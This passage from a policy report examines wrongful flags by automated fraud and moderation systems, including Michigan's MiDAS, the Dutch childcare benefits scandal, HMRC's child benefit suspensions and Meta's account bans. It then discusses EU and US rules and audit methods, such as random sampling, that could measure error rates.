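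Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch. Federal and state auditors then documented the faults, while local journalists kept reporting on individual cases. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the inquiry that produced the 93% figure. In February 2017 the agency settled the lawsuit by agreeing to review its past findings. It finished the review that August, almost four years after MiDAS began, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

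Cahoo and others later sued, but no one was held personally liable for the faults that had been exposed. The district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, because the faults had harmed people in different ways. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*.

### The Dutch model and the law around it

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring model was only one of several causes.

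From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official examined the highest-scoring applications but was not told why the model had selected them. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

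Officials also selected parents without the model. A special team investigated childminding agencies, and when it suspected an agency of fraud, the authority could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients. In 2014 the authority did this to about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven.

The consequences were severe because of how officials and judges applied the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's allowance. A parent with a €10,000 allowance and €200 in missing payments might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

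Suppose a model sends 1,000 applications to officials and 900 of them are correct, so its precision is 10%. If officials ask for a document and keep paying in the meantime, the 900 families lose an hour each. If officials stop payments first and reclaim a year's allowance over one missing receipt, the same model contributes to hundreds of families falling into debt. Improving its precision would reduce the number of families affected, but not the harm to each one.

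The parents knew about the errors for years before the public did. They and their lawyer fought the authority in court, but judges often sided with the authority. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, working with several members of parliament, then uncovered much of what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, blaming ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges, and the government resigned a month later.

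The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. That total includes parents selected in ways other than by the model and covers only those who applied, so it isn't a count of the model's false positives. The scheme also compensates people for how officials treated them, even if the original suspicion had some basis. Estimating the model's error rate would require a separate review of a random sample of the applications it flagged.

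### Child benefit and missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. In 2025, it compared its records with Home Office air travel data to find parents who had moved abroad. The matching used no AI model, and staff made the decisions to suspend payments, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

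HMRC had tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It excluded from the sample people whose payroll records showed a job in Britain, then suspended payments to 3,656 others and asked them for evidence. It concluded that 61% of those 3,656 were ineligible.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check because it was using temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do it. It also began sending people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office searched for absences over a five-year period instead of one year, and HMRC noticed this change only after the expansion had begun.

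By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The travel data covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned. The data also included people who had booked a flight but never boarded. One such family's child had a seizure at departure, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. In Northern Ireland, many people had flown out but come home through Dublin and across the land border. Of the 826 families HMRC investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible.

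HMRC's chief executive gave the latest count in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed that about 14,400 families, or 61%, were eligible. The proportion had changed a great deal before then.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
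| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

In December, about 92% of the closed cases were false positives. Families who still lived in Britain had good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC took longer to close the cases of those who didn't reply. An error rate calculated from the closed cases at that point would have been about 30 percentage points too high.

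HMRC's earlier announcements also don't match this table. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC said in January it had restored about 17,000 payments and found 1,109 families non-compliant. The number of open cases is almost the same in both counts, so about 3,900 families seem to have moved from "restored" to "ineligible". Perhaps HMRC restored some payments before it had finished checking, but Marks doesn't explain the difference.

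The final number of wrongful suspensions depends on the families who never answered. In January there were 5,600 of them, and HMRC presumed they had left the country. If all of them were eligible, the number wrongly suspended would be about 20,000, or 84%. That is unlikely, but some may have moved within Britain and never received the letters. Some families counted as eligible may also not have been, because HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

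The 85% in Michigan and the 61% in Britain can't be compared directly, because Michigan's reviewers counted every finding based on a failure to reply as wrong, whereas HMRC treated a failure to reply as confirming its suspicion.

### What the payroll check would have caught

When HMRC ran a simpler payroll check in the autumn, it restored payments to 5,327 families. Running that check before suspending anyone would have avoided about 37% of the wrongful suspensions, but about 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments temporarily.

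HMRC could have found the problem much sooner by reviewing a small random sample. By the end of August it had opened about 1,500 enquiries. If it had telephoned 100 of those families at random and found 61 eligible, the margin of error would have been about 10 percentage points, small enough to show that the scheme was doing much worse than the pilot, where 39% of the suspended families were eligible. After August, HMRC suspended payments to another 22,000 families.

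HMRC tracked ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but had no targets for how claimants fared. Calls rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later, but general complaints about child benefit didn't increase. Reports of wrongly suspended payments emerged first in Northern Ireland and then across Britain, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Members of Parliament took up the issue, and HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, about three months after it began.

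By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation for the mistakes, compared with estimated savings of £60 million. The larger consequences were the staff time used, more than 22,500 telephone calls and a loss of public trust.

### Meta's account bans

Many Facebook and Instagram users contested bans on their accounts in 2025, but there has been no public recount like those in Michigan and Britain. In January 2026, the Oversight Board agreed to review a permanent account ban for the first time. Meta chose the case, in which an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

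In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban. One correct ban that Meta selected for review does not show how often its bans are wrong. The case is better evidence that Meta misses violations, since it acted on the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew.

The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who said that Meta had banned them for no reason or for a wrong one. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had lost their accounts after strangers took them over. Some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review.

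The Board could not check these accounts individually, and its rules don't allow it to hear appeals from banned users. The 750 comments don't show what share of bans are mistakes. If a company bans 10 million accounts, an error rate of 1% means 100,000 people are wrongly banned, and a rate of 0.01% means 1,000 are. Either group could produce 750 comments. Appeals Centre Europe's 35% overturn rate for suspensions doesn't establish the error rate either, because it comes from fewer than 150 cases.

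The comments are more useful for showing where to look for errors. Meta could re-review a sample of the accounts it banned for child exploitation. The Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, by region and language, which would at least supply the denominator for an error rate. It also argues that an appeal is ineffective if it only reruns the same automated process on the same information.

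Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only restriction it applies before a permanent ban is blocking live broadcasts. The Board would prefer more intermediate penalties because they are more proportionate. They would also leave more evidence, since a user's behavior after a 30-day suspension can show whether they have changed, which can't be observed after a permanent ban.

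### Lawsuits, journalists, auditors and complaints

How quickly errors surfaced depended largely on how soon people noticed that something had happened to them.

| | What people noticed | Time until the practice stopped | What came before the change | Who counted the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Often a seized tax refund or wages, months or years later | 22 months | A lawsuit and many appeals | The agency |
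| Dutch childcare allowance | Stopped payments and large debts | More than five years | Court cases, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Nobody for the model; a compensation scheme counts victims |
| UK child benefit | A missing payment | About three months | Telephone calls, journalists and members of parliament | HMRC, with a review by the National Audit Office |
| Meta's bans | A lost account | No general halt | User complaints | Nobody |

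Complaints were the fastest way to expose errors when many people had the same problem at once. Families in Northern Ireland could describe a specific fault, the missing return flight, which journalists could understand and HMRC could check. The Dutch parents complained for years, but officials could treat each of them as a separate suspected fraudster.

Lawsuits were slow, but in Michigan they let outsiders force the agency to review old findings and bring its decision rules and internal documents into court, which complaints could not do. However, a lawsuit succeeds only if the judge thinks the rule is wrong or misapplied. Dutch judges upheld the harsh reading of the law for years, so parents' losses in court looked like proof of guilt.

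Auditors explained the failures best because they could examine data and interview staff, but most of their work came after the damage. The main federal and state reports on MiDAS came out after the agency had switched off automatic findings, and the National Audit Office published its review eight months after HMRC stopped opening cases. A partial exception is Michigan's state auditor, who criticised the handling of undeliverable mail in a July 2015 memorandum, shortly before the switch-off.

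### Why these error rates don't carry over

People know about these failures because they were large enough to attract attention. Suppose 10% of flags are wrong in each of 950 fraud-detection systems and 80% are wrong in each of another 50, for an average of 13.5% across all systems. If outsiders expose 1% of the better systems and 40% of the worse ones, the average among the exposed systems will be about 57%. Someone who judged the field by its scandals would overestimate the average error rate about fourfold.

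Scandals can also make the worst systems look rarer than they are. A programme that flags 50 people a year and is wrong about 45 of them may never attract a journalist or a class action, particularly if those people don't know about one another. Programmes that flag people in secret, such as watchlists, may also escape attention. The known cases mostly involve large numbers of people who lost money or an account and could tell others about it.

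HMRC's routine enquiries allow a rare comparison with programmes that didn't become scandals. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC found fraud or error in 50% of its other child benefit enquiries and around 40% of its earlier tax credit enquiries. The expanded travel-data scheme, at 39% ineligible, was about as accurate as the tax credit enquiries. It probably drew more attention because HMRC stopped thousands of families' payments within a few weeks, before asking them where they lived.

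## Rules and institutions that could make hidden errors visible

Michigan's unemployment agency and HMRC counted their mistakes only after pressure from lawsuits, journalists and politicians. A law could instead require operators to measure errors while a system is still running. Some laws nearly do this already, but they cover online platforms much better than banks or security agencies.

### The Digital Services Act

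Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether software was involved and how to appeal. Without this notice, few people could appeal. But the duty doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam, and the platform decides what counts as spam. So if a filter mistakes a small shop's posts for spam, the owner may never find out.

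Platforms must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. This wording doesn't specify which indicator to use, which cases to test or who should judge them. TikTok could therefore change its definition of an error from one report to the next. Under the newer EU template, platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall, but they still choose the test cases. A stricter rule could require them to report the share of randomly sampled automated removals that reviewers judge wrong without knowing the original verdict, along with the sample size and results by language.

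Even then, platforms would be judging themselves by their own rules. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions rather than responding to reports of content illegal under EU or national law.

Users have at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform can't let software alone decide the appeal. They can also go to a certified outside body, but its decisions aren't binding. The Commission presents almost 50 million reversals in two years as a success for users' rights. They were a success for the users concerned, but successful appeals give only a minimum count of mistakes.

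Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay an independent firm to audit them every year. The firm can demand any relevant data, so it could draw its own sample of removals and have its own reviewers judge them. But its job is to check whether the platform complies with the Act, and a platform can arguably comply with the duty on error rates by publishing almost any indicator. An auditor could therefore approve a largely uninformative figure. The platform also chooses the firm, which gives auditors a commercial reason not to be too strict.

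Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks and the platforms' efforts to reduce them. This access may prove the most useful thing the Act requires, because researchers could ask for the removed posts themselves, which the public database leaves out. Platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and researchers can study only the posts a platform has kept.

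### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. Providers of systems for these uses must build in automatic logs and human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The table shows how the Act would treat the kinds of system discussed so far. The rows on fraud, money laundering and benefits follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which may still change.

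| System | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Model that blocks card payments | Not high-risk |
| Tool that looks for forged documents in loan applications | Not high-risk if detecting fraud is its main purpose |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Not high-risk unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Tool that flags benefit applications for investigation | High-risk, even if an official makes the decision |
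| Police profiling of suspects, or risk assessment of people entering the EU | Generally high-risk |
| Social media moderation | Not on the high-risk list |
| Software that only follows rules written by people | Probably not AI under the Act |

The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts tools that detect financial fraud, presumably to avoid slowing down banks' defences. But the guidelines give forged bank statements as a typical example of what these tools detect, and accusations about altered statements led to two of the British fraud markers. The exemption would be easier to defend if another law made banks measure wrongful refusals, but the EU's fraud statistics leave out blocked payments.

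The guidelines treat benefit fraud differently because a flag can delay or stop payments that people depend on. The Dutch childcare model would probably have been classed as high-risk. MiDAS and HMRC's flight matching probably wouldn't have been, even if they had operated in the EU, because they followed fixed rules. Losing income through an error does the same harm whether a fixed rule or a model caused it.

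The EU AI Act allows more secrecy for police and border systems than for other high-risk systems. Agencies register them in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. Software that compares airline bookings with criteria set by officials may also fall outside the Act, since the Court of Justice has barred self-learning AI from that task.

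The duty to state a system's accuracy also lets providers choose a flattering measure. A company that tests a benefit-fraud model on past investigations can calculate its precision among the investigated claims. It can't know how much fraud the other claims contained, so any recall figure depends on assumptions.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. The duties will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

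Lawmakers rejected one proposal that would have hidden more systems. Even if a system's use is on the list of high-risk uses, its provider can argue that the system is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register their systems, but lawmakers kept the requirement in a simpler form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

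The amended law also lets equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents about AI systems through the regulator. This won't help with an exempt fraud model if the Act never required documents for it.

### American rules for government AI

The main AI rules for US federal agencies come from a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum safeguards for these systems or stop using them.

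The safeguards include testing before launch, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The list doesn't include rechecking a random sample of flags. An agency could therefore meet the requirements by monitoring complaints, which would miss most of the people who don't know a system flagged them.

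Agencies can also avoid the safeguards. They can argue that a score is only one of several things an officer considers, or run the system as a small, short pilot. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, although Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* notes that the agency must publish the waiver with a justification. Intelligence agencies are exempt, so the safeguards wouldn't cover a model that helped the National Counterterrorism Center choose names for the terrorist watchlist.

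FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 systems and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy had relabelled two systems, including an AI assistant for Microsoft's office software, as not high-impact. That may well be correct, because an assistant that helps staff write documents is rarely used to decide anything about a member of the public. But outsiders can't tell whether a relabelling is justified or an evasion unless the agency explains how it uses the system.

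The Department of Homeland Security, which runs airport screening, border checks and the travel redress programme, had published no update by the time of FedScoop's report. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's new policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses.

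### Message scanning as a test of error reporting

The EU has tried requiring operators to report false positives. Its privacy rules normally bar messaging services from scanning private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. Each service using the exemption had to publish the number and rate of its errors every year. When the Commission reviewed the reports in 2023, it found the data too uneven to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion.

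A service can calculate very different error rates from the same results. In a hypothetical case, a service scans a billion images and flags 10,000. Its staff reject 2,000 flags and report the other 8,000 to the authorities. Later, 100 users appeal and 20 win. The service could give its error rate as 20% (rejected flags), 0.25% (reports reversed on appeal) or 0.0002% (rejected flags as a share of all images scanned). None of these figures shows how many of the 8,000 reports concerned a real offence.

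The exemption was also due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed a two-year extension, while the European Parliament wanted a shorter, narrower one. Talks with member states failed, and Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed for more than three months. In July, the EU reinstated it until April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

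The deadline therefore led to a new debate and narrower rules, but it doesn't seem to have produced better evidence. In an open letter, more than 800 scientists and researchers questioned the reliability of the detection technology, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*. The Commission pointed out that reports of newly created abuse material had increased more than 200-fold in three years.

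That is a serious reason to act, but it doesn't show how much abuse the scanning prevents. Reports can rise because there is more abuse, because AI makes such images easier to produce, or because services have got better at finding them. A drop in reports while the exemption was suspended wouldn't show how much scanning prevents either, since services that aren't scanning will report less even if abuse stays the same. The number of children police identified through these reports would be better evidence of benefit.

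### Bodies that can look inside

When the public can't see the evidence, a body with access can examine it on the public's behalf, but most of these bodies can't order an operator to change anything.

| Body | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Agencies' records and staff | Agencies can keep sensitive findings out of its public reports |
| Inspectors general | Records inside their own department | The president can dismiss them |
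| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism files | It needs three members for a quorum and has one |
| Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act | The content a platform or user sends them | Platforms can withhold content and ignore decisions |

GAO is the most secure of the American bodies because it works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. But its full watchlist report from March 2025 remains restricted, and the public version omits whatever the agencies considered too sensitive. Congress can see more, so GAO's work can still lead to changes, but outside researchers can't check its analysis.

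Inspectors general know their departments better than any outsider, but their independence depends partly on the president choosing not to fire them. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost most of its members the same month, days after it published its watchlist report. Its staff still write reports under rules for periods without a quorum. In April 2026, they published one on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. According to Nextgov, the report largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be missing threats because it was searching less often for information about Americans. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from more than 57,000 in 2023.

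The warning could be right, but the drop in searches doesn't show whether the FBI gave up useful searches or needless ones. To find out, the Board's staff could take a random sample of the 2023 searches and check how many led to anything. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report because the Board had only one member left, a Republican who had served in Trump's first administration. Even if the staff did careful work, readers who can't see the classified evidence have to rely on the Board's independence.

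Appeals Centre Europe and similar bodies rely on platforms for the content they review, but platforms often withhold the content of suspended accounts. These bodies also have an incentive to side with users. Users choose which body to approach, and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body known for favouring users could attract more cases and earn more. Regulators could check for such bias by sending the same sample of disputes to several bodies and comparing their decisions.

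The EU's AI Office will have stronger powers over some companies, mainly for systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order these companies to give it access to a system and to keep the data it needs, and it can fine them if they don't. An order to keep data would be especially useful for checking a system's refusals, because a company may otherwise delete the conversations before anyone can judge them again. But the AI Office can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act, which doesn't generally require companies to count wrongful refusals.

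### Why incident reports miss wrongful flags

Industries such as aviation learn a lot from incident reports. A pilot who nearly hits another plane knows that something went wrong and can report it. The AI Act will similarly require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including violations of fundamental rights. But a wrongful flag may go unnoticed because the operator thinks it was correct and the person affected doesn't know about it.

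Suppose an agency wrongly flags 10,000 people. If 5% of them learn about the flag, half of those can tell that it was a mistake, and a tenth of that group report it, the number of reports is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 25

If the agency starts notifying everyone and the other shares stay the same, there will be 500 reports. The agency would look 20 times worse, although it made no additional mistakes. A regulator that punishes agencies for receiving many reports would encourage them not to notify people.

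Misses are more likely to be reported because they leave victims. An incident database would therefore contain many frauds and attacks that systems failed to stop, and few cases where they wrongly stopped someone. Anyone who used it to set a system's strictness would probably set it too high. Incident reports are still useful for finding specific faults, such as HMRC's missing return flights, but they can't replace a random sample.

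### Samples judged by outsiders

A regulator could draw a random sample of an operator's past flags and have outside reviewers judge them. This would work for posts, benefit decisions and many account bans, where enough evidence remains after the block. The operator would have to keep that evidence for a set time and give the regulator a complete log of its decisions.

Reviewing a sample of decisions is much cheaper than having a person check every one. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 25,000 hours. Checking 385 takes about 96 hours and measures the error rate to within five percentage points at worst. The saving matters because operators may object to the cost of human review. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human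 in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

A large platform needs a bigger sample, because it should measure each language separately. Reviewers would have to judge about 9,240 removals to estimate a precision of around 90% to within three points in all 24 official EU languages. If three people each spend five minutes on every removal, the work takes 2,310 hours. At €40 an hour, that is about €92,000, not counting management or the difficulty of finding reviewers who read Maltese. A company that makes more than 200 million moderation decisions in six months can afford that.

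Operators who know in advance which cases outsiders will review can handle those cases more carefully, so the regulator should draw the sample after the decisions are made. Operators could still lose the evidence for embarrassing cases. Suppose reviewers ask for 385 removed posts, 40 are missing, and 30 of the other 345 were wrongly removed. The error rate in the sample is then between 7.8% and 18.2%, depending on how many of the missing posts were wrongly removed. If the regulator publishes both figures and bases any penalty on the higher one, the operator has a reason to keep better records.

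It is harder to prevent operators from switching to actions that the sample doesn't cover. For example, a platform could show doubtful posts to almost nobody instead of deleting them. The regulator would have to sample from every type of action that restricts a post, including ones that users can't easily notice.

Privacy is another serious objection, because outsiders would read private messages, benefit files or illegal images. A regulator can limit the risk by having vetted reviewers work in a secure room and publishing only totals. For the most sensitive files, an official body such as an inspector general would be a better reviewer than a university or private company.

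### Release samples with a limit on losses

Reviewing old decisions doesn't work well for blocked payments, so a regulator could instead require large banks to let a small random sample of these payments go through. The earlier discussion of ethics suggests that this is defensible only for losses the bank can fully repay.

Suppose a bank has to release 500 flagged payments a year, none above £200. Fraud losses on these payments would be at most £100,000, and the bank would know its precision for payments of this size to within 4.4 percentage points. The law would have to make the bank immediately refund everybody affected, including shops, and protect it from penalties for letting the payments through. The law would also have to exclude payments that might breach sanctions or fund terrorism.

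A bank could make its model look better or worse by choosing which payments to release. The regulator can prevent this by supplying the random numbers and checking them against the bank's log. Thieves could try to exploit the releases, but a fixed yearly limit would keep their gains small. Criminals would also learn little from a published precision figure, since it doesn't reveal which features the model uses.

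Banks might still object to paying for fraud that they could have stopped. A regulator could start by only requiring banks to report how many payments they refuse and how many of those payments customers later confirm as genuine. This would give only a minimum count of false positives, but the official European statistics don't include even that.

### Notice by default, delayed where necessary

Lawmakers could require operators to tell people when they are flagged, or later if there is a specific reason for secrecy. American wiretap law works roughly this way. The judge who approves a wiretap must normally ensure that the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after the wiretap ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause.

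The main objection to notice is that it would warn real suspects, which is also the reason for the watchlist's secrecy. Delaying notice would reduce this risk more than having a redress office reply truthfully to every inquiry, because someone who hears nothing can't tell whether they were never flagged or a judge has postponed the letter.

A terrorist watchlist is a difficult case because a listing can last for years and investigators may always want more time. A law could require notice after two years unless a judge approves a further delay. For the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list, that would mean about 3,000 decisions a year, or 12 per working day. The government could start with people who have already complained, of whom there were only 268 in 2022 and 2023.

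Judges might approve nearly every delay, especially if they hear only from the government. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would at least reveal this. The security-cleared lawyers the Board suggested could also argue the other side, and a public fund could pay for them so that redress doesn't depend on a person's wealth.

Late notice may not help much, because someone who hears in 2030 about a payment from 2026 may no longer have the messages that would explain it. Agencies that delay notice should therefore have to preserve evidence in the person's favour as well as evidence against them.

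### Expiry dates

Some critics want security programmes to end unless the government can show that they work. An article in Just Security, for example, calls on Congress to demand proof that the watchlists improve national security. An expiry date for a programme would shift the burden of proof from critics, who can't see the evidence, to the agency that holds it.

That burden may be impossible to meet for rare attacks, so a strict rule would end useful programmes along with useless ones. A lenient rule that accepted a break-even analysis would change little, because almost any programme can pass one. Lawmakers could instead ask for evidence that agencies can produce, such as covert tests, a fair comparison with random searches and the error rate in a random sample of flags. Because this evidence can be collected, an agency would have no good excuse for lacking it when its programme comes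 up for renewal.

The message-scanning rules show why those requirements need to be settled at the start. The services had to report errors, but their data weren't comparable, so lawmakers voted without knowing how often the technology was wrong. If the 2021 rules had defined a false positive and required a common sampling method, Parliament would have had several years of usable figures by 2026.

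Ending a programme suddenly can also harm the people it protects. For benefit checks, a government could let a programme lapse region by region, in random order, and use random audits of claims to compare overpayments in regions with and without it. The difference would estimate the harm prevented, which an agency can't learn from its own flags. This wouldn't work for airport security, because attacks are too rare to compare and an attacker could choose an airport where the checks had ended.
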